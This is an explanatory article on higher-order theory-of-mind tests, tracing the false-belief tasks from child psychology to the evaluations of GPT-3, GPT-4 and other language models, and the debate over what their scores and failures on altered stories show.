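# Higher-order theory-of-mind tests for language models and what they show

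## What is theory of mind, and how is it tested?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, intentions and feelings to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. People rely on it when they work out why a friend has gone to the wrong café, or when they keep quiet about a surprise party. Psychologists have studied it in children since the early 1980s, mostly by telling a short story and then asking what one of the characters thinks, such as where Ben thinks the cake is. Since 2023 researchers have given the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict how a passage continues from very large amounts of text. They have also used harder stories, with questions about what one character believes another believes, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is.

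The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used it for the ability to ascribe mental states, such as wanting, knowing and believing, to oneself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung overhead or lay outside his cage. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and was correct in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff explained her choices by proposing that she took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to reach them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists at first concluded that chimpanzees lack a theory of mind and set the question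 aside, but it led developmental psychologists to ask when children acquire one.

### Why the belief has to be false

Premack and Woodruff discussed other possible explanations for Sarah's choices. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the step that completed it, or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. Neither explanation requires Sarah to track the actor's beliefs separately from the facts, because the actor's beliefs about the bananas matched the facts.

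In a reply published the same year, *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) suggested a way round this. The experimenters could change the situation without the actor knowing: "Let her see that the key is turned while he is not looking". Sarah would then know something the actor did not, and her prediction would show whether she had taken his ignorance into account.

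In a false-belief task, a child predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Suppose Ben knows that the cake is in the tin. A child who understands belief will say that Ben will look in the tin, but so will a child who has no notion of belief and simply names the place where the cake is. Now suppose somebody moves the cake to the fridge while Ben is out. The child who simply names the cake's location will say "the fridge", while the child who considers what Ben believes will say "the tin". As Bloom and German (2000) describe the reasoning behind the design, a child who answers "the tin" has shown an understanding that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action.

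### The classic stories

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the cupboard. This design is called the unexpected-transfer task.

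Each child in the 1983 experiment saw two such scenes. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits. The youngest children pointed to where the object really was. They were not guessing, since a child who guessed between the two places would have got both scenes right about a quarter of the time. Children in the middle group remembered where the object had been at first in about 80% of their errors, so forgetting was not their main problem.

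Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the test for use with autistic children. In their version Sally puts an object away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she returns. The Sally-Anne story has since become the standard form of the test. Bloom and German pointed out that the task is still not easy. The child must follow two characters, notice that Sally could not have seen the move, and remember both the old place and the new one. Experimenters therefore add control questions about where the object was at the beginning and where it is now, and they commonly discard the answers of children who get these wrong.

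A second kind of control changes the story. In a true-belief control, Sally stays and watches Anne move the object, so the right answer is the new place. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) explain that psychologists introduced it to check that young children weren't failing just because stories with questions at the end are hard for them. Three-year-olds typically pass the true-belief version and fail the false-belief one. The control also detects people who always name the first hiding place, because they pass every false-belief story but fail the true-belief version.

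The unexpected-contents task produces a false belief without moving anything. The experimenter shows the child a familiar container, such as a Smarties tube or a crayon box, and asks what is in it. Shown the crayon box, the child says crayons, then opens it and finds candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) credit the task to two papers from 1986 and 1987, and note that children younger than four or five typically name the actual contents. The experimenter can also ask what the child thought before opening the box, and young children are wrong about their own past belief just as often as they are about Mary's.

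That last finding comes from the largest review of these experiments, *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), which pooled 178 studies. Nearly all of them offered two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Children scored below that until about 3 years and 5 months, reached it at about 3 years and 8 months, and were reliably above it from the age of 4. Scores did not measurably differ whether the story was about a moved object or a misleading box, whether the character was a doll or a real person, or whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look or what he would think. Some changes, such as presenting the move as a deliberate trick on Maxi, did raise scores, but they helped at every age, and children still moved from wrong to right answers as they got older.

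In 1985, Perner and Wimmer introduced a test of whether children can reason about a person's belief about another person's belief. In the version retold by Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (1994) in *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism*, John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Later, each learns that the van has moved to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. Children are asked where John thinks Mary will go to buy her ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that Mary has heard about the move. A child who answers based on where the van is, or where Mary believes it is, will wrongly say the church. Children generally pass at about 6 or 7.

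Much of that delay may be due to the length of the story. Kate Sullivan, Deborah Zaitchik and Helen Tager-Flusberg wrote shorter ones. In one, a mother has hidden a puppy in the basement for her son Peter's birthday and, to keep the surprise, tells him that he is getting a toy. Peter finds the puppy without her noticing. His grandmother then telephones and asks the mother what Peter thinks he is getting. The child has to say what the mother will reply, and the right answer is "a toy". Almost half of the preschoolers in their sample could answer such a question and justify the answer. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan then gave stories of this kind to 12 autistic participants and 12 with intellectual disabilities, all of whom had already passed a simple false-belief task. Seven of the autistic participants and eight of the others got both stories right. From these small groups, the researchers concluded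 that once someone can handle one belief, a second layer mostly adds to the load on memory and language. When explaining their answers, most who answered correctly mentioned the mother's lie or her wish to surprise Peter, and none of them said that she didn't know Peter knew about the puppy.

### Counting the layers

The order of a question is the number of mental states nested in it, not counting that of the person or model answering. "Where is the van?" has order zero, "Where does Mary think the van is?" has order one, and "Where does John think Mary thinks the van is?" has order two. Higher-order questions have order two or more. The same story can be used to ask questions of different orders. In an example from *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Ayla moves a chocolate from a drawer to a toy box and doesn't know that Murat is watching through the window.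 The correct answer to both "Where is the chocolate?" and "Where will Murat look for it?" is "toy box", but the correct answer to "Where does Ayla think Murat will look for it?" is "drawer".

Some authors count differently. They treat the respondent as the first level, on the ground that anyone who answers a question about Ben's belief must hold a belief about Ben's belief. The title of Wimmer and Perner's 1983 paper, *Beliefs about beliefs*, fits that way of thinking, although the children had only Maxi's belief to work out. Most child psychologists leave the respondent out. In *Shall I Trust You?*, a study of children and robots, even the phrase "I think that you think" stands for first-order theory of mind. The same question therefore carries two labels:

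| Question | Order, respondent not counted | Order, respondent counted |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the cake? | 0 | 1 |
| Where does Ben think the cake is? | 1 | 2 |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? | 2 | 3 |

A score is one lower on the left-hand count than on the right-hand one. This difference matters most near the limit of what people can follow. Premack and Woodruff remarked in passing that "only about four steps make our species uncomfortable", and psychologists later measured the limit in adults with the Imposing Memory Task, which uses long social stories. A question with more layers may not always take more steps of reasoning, because two layers may depend on the same event in the story.

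### Giving the tests to a language model

A language model receives the story and the question as text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the final step of its computation, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). An experimenter can turn those probabilities into a score in several ways.

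The most natural format is free text, where the model writes an answer and a person or program compares it with the correct one. This is closest to how people use a chatbot, but somebody has to decide how to score a reply such as "in the basket, unless she saw Anne". Replies can also differ between runs because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

Multiple choice removes the problem of marking, but what a score means depends heavily on the number of options. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) uses four sets of test questions, with between 2 and 15 options. Guessing earns 50% with two options and just under 7% with fifteen. The experimenter can ask the model to write the letter of its choice, or can look at the probabilities instead. Saxena and colleagues computed the probability the model assigned to each option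 as a continuation of the question, and took the most probable option as its answer. The probability of an option several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so long options tend to come out less probable than short ones unless the experimenter corrects for length.

The simplest way to use a model's probabilities is to compare those of two words. The experimenter presents a statement, such as "Amy thinks that Ben thinks the cake is in the tin", asks whether it is true or false, and checks whether "true" or "false" is more probable as the next word. If the model assigns 0.30 to "true" and 0.20 to "false", the answer counts as "true", even though half of the probability has gone to other words. The method therefore yields an answer to every question, even when the model would have replied with something else if allowed to answer freely.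 It also needs equal numbers of true and false statements, because a model biased towards "true" would get an inflated score if most of the statements were true.

Scores also depend on how much the model writes before it answers. In direct prompting, the experimenter asks for the answer immediately, but a prompt can also tell the model to reason step by step first. Developers have since built this step into "reasoning" models, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as further trained to produce a sequence of intermediate tokens before they respond. Extended thinking is a setting in which that sequence can grow very long. The model can use the extra text to record who saw what, so scores from direct prompting and extended thinking measure different things, even for the same model and stories.

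Psychologists distinguish competence, the understanding that a problem requires, from performance, what the respondent does on the test. Wellman and colleagues note that performance also depends on remembering the story, paying attention and grasping the question. The birthday-puppy story raised children's performance without teaching them anything about minds.

Models' scores also depend on how the test is presented. Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model whose weights (the numbers fixed in training) are public, on questions about nested beliefs with fifteen options each. It got 40.7% right when asked directly and 43.8% when the prompt had it write out the characters' beliefs first. With a few answered questions from the same group of stories in the prompt, it got 60.6%, with no change to its weights. The answered examples may have supplied part of the competence the model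 lacked, so the higher score doesn't show that it had that competence all along. Saxena and colleagues make the same point, and add that errors that persist with every such aid don't prove that a model lacks the competence either.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A reading test in tiny print has low construct validity for people with poor eyesight, because their scores mostly reflect how well they see. A test can therefore be valid for one group and not for another. Psychologists still dispute what the classic tasks measure in children, and Keller and Eisenmann see reason to doubt that tests valid for people can settle whether a language model has a theory of mind.

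## What was the evidence that language models had acquired theory of mind?

Between late 2022 and spring 2024, published scores for language models on questions about belief rose from little better than guessing to the level of adults. The models had improved, but researchers had also used different tests, controls and scoring rules.

### GPT-3 in 2022

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model and one of the largest at the time. One of the paper's two question sets, SocialIQA, has 1,954 questions about everyday situations, each with three possible answers. One question says that Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and asks what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 answered that she would save up for a vacation, which is a more likely plan for Aubrey. GPT-3 got at most 55% of the SocialIQA questions right, more than 30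 percentage points below people, and did worse on questions about minor characters than on those about the main one.

The other set, ToMi, consists of stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test. A computer program writes them and inserts irrelevant sentences at random, so that a model cannot easily learn the pattern they follow. Some questions ask about facts, such as where the object is now. Others ask where a character will look for it (order one) or where one character thinks another will look (order two). Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right.

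GPT-3 answered 90 to 100% of the factual questions correctly, so it had evidently followed the events. But it got only 55 to 60% of the belief questions right, even with up to 24 answered examples in the prompt. With about four examples, it tended to name the object's latest location regardless of what the character had seen, which raised its scores on true-belief questions and lowered them on false-belief questions. It also did worse on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

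Sap and colleagues suspected that the training text was part of the problem. News articles, books and encyclopedias leave out much of what the writer and reader both know, and they tend to follow one protagonist. The researchers therefore doubted that making models larger would be enough to solve the problem.

### Kosinski's forty stories

Less than four months later, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported nearly the opposite in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). He had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new stories, half about unexpected contents and half about unexpected transfers. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside.

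The model had to continue a sentence instead of answering a question. The prompt "She can clearly see that it is full of" tested whether the model had tracked the bag's actual contents. "She loves eating", which came after a statement that Sam was delighted with her find, tested what the model predicted Sam would believe. Each story had three such prompts and a reversed version, which in Sam's case put chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". To solve a task, a model had to complete all six sentences across both versions correctly. GPT-3 davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 70% of the tasks, and davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 93%. Kosinski compared these scores with those of seven-year-olds and nine-year-olds.

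He shuffled the words of a story 10,000 times to check whether word frequency alone could explain the answers. In a story about a cat that somebody moves from a basket to a box, davinci-003 solved only 11% of the shuffled versions. But the scored tasks included no true-belief stories, so a model could have answered every belief question correctly by always attributing a false belief to the character. The preprint offered some evidence against this from a single story, in which davinci-003 changed its prediction when the cat's owner watched the move. Tomer Ullman's reply, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), soon gave examples of small changes that made the model answer incorrectly.

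Kosinski revised the stories and added controls before the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under a new title, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each false-belief story now had three true-belief versions. In Sam's story, she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. In the transfer stories, the character watches the move, hears about it, or the object ends up back where it started. All four stories also had reversed versions, making eight in total, each with one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task.

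| Model | Release | Solved, February 2023 preprint | Solved, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-001 | May 2020 | about 30% | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | January 2022 | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | November 2022 | 93% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | not tested | 20% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 version | not tested | 75% |

For davinci-003, Kosinski measured the effects of the two changes separately. Rewriting the stories lowered its score from 90% (the starting figure in the final version) to 60%, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it to 20%. So davinci-003 could handle the false-belief stories in 24 tasks, but in 16 of those it made at least one mistake when the character knew the truth. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. GPT-4's result is the best evidence in the study, because a model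 that always answered that the character was wrong would fail every control.

The comparison with children is weaker. Kosinski used the review by Wellman and colleagues to match GPT-4's 75% to the performance of six-year-olds, but the experiments in that review mostly scored children on questions that a guess would get right half the time. To solve a task, a model had to complete all 16 prompts correctly, which it would do about once in 65,000 attempts by guessing between two answers. A model that completed each prompt correctly 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only about 19% of the tasks, and at 98% it would solve about 72%. Real errors probably cluster in the harder stories, but a modest difference in accuracy can still look like a difference of several years in age. The ages also depended on the reference data. Davinci-002's 70% matched seven-year-olds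 in February and six-year-olds in a March 2023 version of the preprint.

Kosinski considered three explanations for the correct answers. The models might have recalled similar stories from their training text, used some pattern in the wording, or tracked what the characters believed. He thought recall and wording patterns probably accounted for some answers, but that a superficial pattern was unlikely to produce the right mix of answers across eight nearly identical stories. He left readers to decide whether GPT-4 has a theory of mind. Following the mathematician Alan Turing, he added that the difference between having the ability and behaving as if one had it matters little in practice. He was less guarded in an interview for PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), where he called language models "in essence, models of the human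 mind".

According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the classic tasks do not measure it in people. But the tasks could also be valid for children and not for language models. In a letter to the journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), Pang, Pang and colleagues accepted that Kosinski had included controls against simple rules of thumb, but asked for tests of associative learning as well. They pointed to animal research, where scientists have spent decades ruling out simpler explanations one at a time and combining results from many different experiments.

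### Single examples

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on their early trials of GPT-4. They gave it problems modelled on the classic tasks and concluded that it had "a very advanced theory of mind" (quoted in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). Their evidence was largely individual exchanges with the model.

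An exchange of this kind can show that a model can produce a particular answer, but not how often it does so or how many other prompts the experimenters tried. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) includes two examples that would support opposite conclusions if printed separately. In one, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly predicted that Natalie would look in box A. In the other, Natalie never leaves the room, and ChatGPT still predicted that she would look in box A first.

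Ullman wrote eight true-belief variants of two of the 40 tasks, and davinci-003 failed them. Kosinski replied that the overall failure rate can't be inferred from a few chosen failures. He also suggested that a model might fail a story about a transparent bag because it had not understood transparency. Both points are fair, but his own controls then showed that davinci-003 often failed true-belief stories.

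On 30 March 2023, Sap and colleagues added results for newer models to their paper, using 400 questions each from SocialIQA and ToMi and giving the models no example answers. GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQA, within 10 points of human accuracy. On ToMi's belief questions it scored 59%, against 60% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They concluded that the claims by Kosinski and by Bubeck and colleagues did not hold. But their result also depended on the format. ToMi's stories consist of short, machine-generated sentences with distracting details, some of its questions are second-order, and GPT-4 had to answer with the letter of an option. Kosinski's stories read more naturally, and the models only had to continue them.

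### GPT-4 against adults

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared adults with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model with publicly available weights. It used five tests: false-belief stories, irony, indirect hints, "strange stories" involving such things as misdirection, and faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it. Each model took every test in 15 separate chats. About 50 people took each test, 250 in all, and follow-up experiments brought the human sample to 1,907. The researchers also wrote new items with the same logic for every previously published test, in case the old items were in the models' training data.

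GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories. The statistical evidence was strong for the strange stories (p = 0.00001) and much weaker for irony and hints (p = 0.04 for each). On the false-belief stories, people and all three models had close to perfect scores, so the test could not show which was better.

The near-perfect score for GPT-3.5 is surprising, because models of that generation solved 20% of Kosinski's tasks and got about 60% of ToMi's belief questions right. The controls may explain part of the difference. In the true-belief stories used by Strachan and colleagues, the second character moves a different object, so the first character's object stays where she left it. A model that always names the place where the character left the object will pass both the false-belief and true-belief stories. The same model would fail Kosinski's controls, in which the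 character sees the move or hears about it. Kosinski also gave no credit for a partly correct task.

Faux pas was the only test on which GPT-4 did worse than people. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. To pass, a model had to say that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt but usually replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero. Of 349 responses from the two models, only two said that the speaker had known. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the rest of the battery, had a perfect score in all but one of its chats.

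Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's failure. It might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might infer both possibilities but be unable to identify the likelier one, or it might identify the likelier one without stating it. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

That result was also flawed, because "didn't know" was the right answer to every story. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three versions each. One implied that the speaker didn't know, another implied that the speaker did, and a neutral one gave no hint. GPT-4's answers shifted with the evidence, as people's did. But it said it was unsure much more often than people did, in 42 of 90 neutral trials compared with 28 of 303. When the story implied that the speaker knew, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 17 of 90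 trials, and people never did. LLaMA2-70B answered no differently when the story implied that the speaker knew than when it gave no hint, and it said that every story contained an offensive remark. Its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

The follow-ups are good evidence that GPT-4 had extracted the relevant information from the stories, and that its answers to the original question did not show this. They don't explain why GPT-4 didn't commit to an answer at first. Strachan and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's efforts to stop its models making things up had also made them avoid any conclusion the text did not fully support, but they could not test this. GPT-4's original reply is also defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew. It counted as an error because people normally answer "no".

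The researchers also gave a reason for caution about the successes. In a false-belief task, people have to set aside what they know about the object's location. A language model has no body and perhaps no viewpoint of its own, so it may not face that difficulty. If so, an adult and a model could give the same answer even though the task is harder for the adult. However, GPT-3 tended to name the object's latest location in ToMi, which suggests that the facts of a story can mislead models too.

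### What "emergent" means here

Kosinski calls an ability emergent if nobody deliberately built it and it arises while a model is learning to do something else, in this case to predict the next word. Human writing often describes people with different beliefs, so a model that keeps track of those beliefs should predict the text better. In his account the ability still depends on the training text, and he calls exposure to stories about mistaken people "central to our argument". He notes that children seem to learn from such stories too.

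Model size can't fully explain the results of Kosinski's experiments. Davinci-001, davinci-002 and davinci-003 all have an estimated 175 billion parameters, or weights, but they solved 0%, 5% and 20% of the final tasks, respectively. *Making sense of transformer success* nevertheless ties the emergence of theory of mind to size, reporting that models with fewer than 100 billion parameters showed none in these experiments and larger ones did.

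One possible source of the ability is the training that OpenAI gave these models after they had learned to predict text. According to Sap and colleagues, davinci-002 was trained further to follow instructions, and davinci-003 was trained further on human feedback about its answers. They suggest that this kind of training, which resembles conversation more than reading does, may help with questions about people. If it does, the ability was not simply a by-product of learning language. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4, so outside researchers cannot check whether anyone taught the model to handle such stories.

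Kosinski's experiment showed that newer models passed more tasks than older ones under strict controls. It was less suited to showing how abruptly the ability appeared, because requiring all 16 answers to be right can make a steady improvement look like a late jump. It also did not isolate the cause. Kosinski's argument about the cause relied on scores rising as models became better at language, but newer models were better at many other things too. He also found that scores on the two kinds of task were almost perfectly correlated across models (r = 0.98) and took this as a sign of one underlying ability, perhaps the detection of false beliefs. However, most of the eleven models had solved no tasks of either kind, so a few strong models produced most of that correlation, and any general improvement in reading could have produced it too. A direct test would compare models whose training differed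 only in the amount of text about people's beliefs, or in whether they had received human feedback.

### The age of the scores

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the versions of GPT-3 are older, so the scores cannot show how current systems would do on the same tests.

Publications from 2026 still rely on models of that generation. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 performs like six- to seven-year-olds on false-belief tasks and as well as adults or better on strange stories. On ToMBench, which has eight kinds of task in English and Chinese, it reports that GPT-4 scored 10.1 points below people, who scored 85.4%. The survey also repeats the preprint's comparison of GPT-3.5 with nine-year-olds, although Kosinski's own controls had since cut that model's score to 20%. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order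 theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) also bases its claim on GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, an older model from Google. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Saxena and colleagues tested, is somewhat newer but too small to show how the strongest current models would do on Kosinski's tasks.

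## What happens when a test story is changed slightly?

A model could answer every belief question in Kosinski's preprint correctly by always attributing a false belief. A small change to the story, with an effect on the right answer that most readers would see, can reveal whether a model is doing this.

In February 2023, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, tested slightly changed stories on davinci-003, the model that had just solved 93% of Kosinski's tasks. For *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, he altered one contents story and one transfer story from Kosinski's preprint in four ways each. He kept Kosinski's method of comparing the probabilities of possible next words.

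### Eight altered stories

The contents story is about Sam and a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the original version, davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% for what Sam believes is in the bag and 82% for what she loves eating.

Each of Ullman's changes removes Sam's reason to believe the label. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. In another she cannot read. In a third, a friend has told her that the bag holds popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and she believes the friend. In the most extreme version, Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself.

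In the original transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and then John comes back. Davinci-003 gave "basket" a 98% probability, both when asked where John thinks the cat is and when asked where he will look for it. In Ullman's first variation, both containers are transparent, so John would see the cat when he enters the room. In the second, the cat is placed on top of the containers instead of inside them, and John looks around when he returns. In the third, Mark phones John to tell him that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. In the fourth, the events are almost unchanged, but the question is about Mark, who should look for the cat in the box because he put it there himself.

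The table gives the probabilities for each version. The "fact" is the bag's actual contents or the cat's actual location, and the "lure" is the word on the label or the cat's old location.

| Change to the story | What the character believes: fact / lure | What Sam loves eating, or where John or Mark will look: fact / lure |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 0% / 95% | 58% / 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 0% / 98% | 15% / 78% |
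| A trusted friend has told Sam the contents | 2% / 97% | 13% / 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 10% / 87% | 35% / 63% |
| Both containers are transparent | 0% / 94% | 2% / 90% |
| The cat is on the containers | 0% / 97% | 25% / 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move | 0% / 97% | 3% / 94% |
| The question is about Mark | 1% / 99% | 43% / 54% |

Davinci-003 chose the lure on 15 of the 16 prompts. The exception left it with inconsistent answers about the transparent bag: it predicted that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate, and that she is delighted because she loves popcorn. Ullman first reported a wrong answer on that prompt too, but later found that an extra space before one of the sentences had made "chocolate" the likelier word. Because the answer changes with a stray space, it is poor evidence either way.

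The story in which Sam cannot read also has a flaw. She can't see inside the bag either, so she has no reason to believe it contains popcorn. Ullman's standard was only that she should not believe it contains chocolate, but a comparison between two words doesn't allow the answer that she doesn't know what is in the bag.

In the other seven stories, the right answer is always where things actually are, so a model that reported only that would pass them all. Davinci-003 had passed the original false-belief stories, so its errors suggest that it instead attributes a false belief whenever a story looks like the classic test.

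### The same changes on a larger scale

Ullman altered only two stories. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) applied his changes to all 40 of Kosinski's original stories wherever they fitted. The resulting 183 questions include the original false-belief stories and new true-belief ones in which the label is correct. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from his owner.

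GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of the belief questions about the original transfer stories. Its score fell to 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move, and to 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got every question wrong when the containers were transparent or when the object was on the containers instead of in them. Shapira and colleagues generated the answers several times and got similar results, so the errors were consistent.

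Davinci-002, an older and generally weaker model, did better on three of these changes. It scored 93.8% on questions about the other person, 71.4% when the object was on the containers and 66.7% when the containers were transparent. A model that often names the object's actual location will do well on changes where that is the right answer, and davinci-002 did worse on the original false-belief stories, so its higher scores are unlikely to show better understanding.

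Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer models might have done the opposite. People seldom write down what is obvious, and stories in which everybody knows the truth are dull, so text about beliefs tends to concern mistaken ones. Developers had also trained the newer models to be helpful, which may make the models treat every detail as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

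The altered stories were one of six sets of questions that Shapira and colleagues gave to 15 models. The others were SocialIQA, ToMi, and sets on short scenes with moving shapes, on faux pas, and on inferences such as whether "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk" implies that Ann thinks there is milk. The researchers also calculated a baseline for each set, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. The best model scored 96% on the moving shapes, where the baseline was 52%. On the inferences about knowing and thinking, no model beat the baseline of 63%, and GPT-4 scored 43%. On faux pas, GPT-4 answered 74% of the individual questions correctly but got all the questions right for only 27% of the stories, slightly below the baseline of 30%.

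The prompt's format also affected scores. On SocialIQA, GPT-4's score fell from 79% to 72% when the prompt told it to reason step by step first, while davinci-003's rose from 60% to 68%. Shapira and colleagues argue that a robust ability should not depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

### How much should a failure count?

Ullman argued that failures of this kind should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly, such as 5 × 5, but fails at 213 × 261, it would be a mistake to report a success rate above 99%, because the failure suggests that the machine memorised answers and never learned to multiply. He also thought that researchers should start from a strong presumption against theory of mind in machines, since people readily see minds in things that have none, such as the wind. Shapira and colleagues were stricter, stating that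 a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

The comparison with multiplication works only if the harder question is easy for anyone who has the ability. Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they would lose track of the intermediate results. Ullman assumed that his changes put no such extra load on people. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, a 2025 review he co-wrote, still says that changes to the contents story "would presumably be trivial for humans".

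Strachan and colleagues had already given alterations like Ullman's to 757 people in a control study for their comparison of GPT-4 with adults. The GPT models did badly, as in the earlier experiments, but people also failed on half of the alterations. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) notes that people had trouble with the transparent container in the contents story, among other changes.

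Adults who fail such a story presumably still have a theory of mind. They may have skimmed the story or mistaken it for the familiar puzzle. The strict rule would deny them the ability, so it can't be right as it stands. A model's error is weak evidence about the model if people also get the story wrong, but much stronger evidence if people find it easy. Ullman's warning about averages still holds. GPT-4 passed nearly all the original transfer stories but failed every one with a transparent box, and a combined score would have hidden this systematic fault.

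A wrong answer may also come from something other than faulty reasoning about beliefs. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether models and people had stuck to a familiar script or had overlooked that one can see through glass. Shapira and colleagues concede that the transparent-container story requires knowledge of physics, which a blind baby would presumably lack too.

They answer that the models also failed stories without such demands. They rewrote ToMi's questions as sentences to complete, as Kosinski had, and left out the second-order ones. GPT-4 scored 52% on the rest, compared with 87% on Kosinski's transfer stories. ToMi's stories don't depend on glass or labels, but their distracting sentences may test careful reading as much as reasoning about beliefs.

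### Between seeing and believing

Pi and colleagues tested Kosinski's suggestion that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it did not understand transparency. They added to the story the inference the model might have missed, changed as little else as possible, and checked whether the model's answers improved.

The test used 14 stories about the contents of transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label, and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each version of each story 20 times, giving 280 answers per version. Guessing would get about half of them right.

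| What the researchers changed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the container is "transparent") | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

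Explaining transparency made no difference. Mentioning that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, but both models still chose the label more often than not. GPT-4 became reliable only with the further detail that she recognises the contents.

The successful version is longer than the original and puts more words between the label and the question, so Pi and colleagues ran two more checks on GPT-4. In the first, they changed one word so that Anna recognises what the label says instead of what is inside, and the model scored 27%. In the second, she "visualizes" the contents, and it scored 56%. The extra length and the mention of a mental act therefore explain part of the improvement, but not most of it.

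These results weaken Kosinski's explanation but don't fully rule it out, since a model can state that people see through glass and still not use that fact. They also count against the idea that GPT-4 only matched stories to ones in its training data, because the version it solved is no closer to the classic test than the version it failed.

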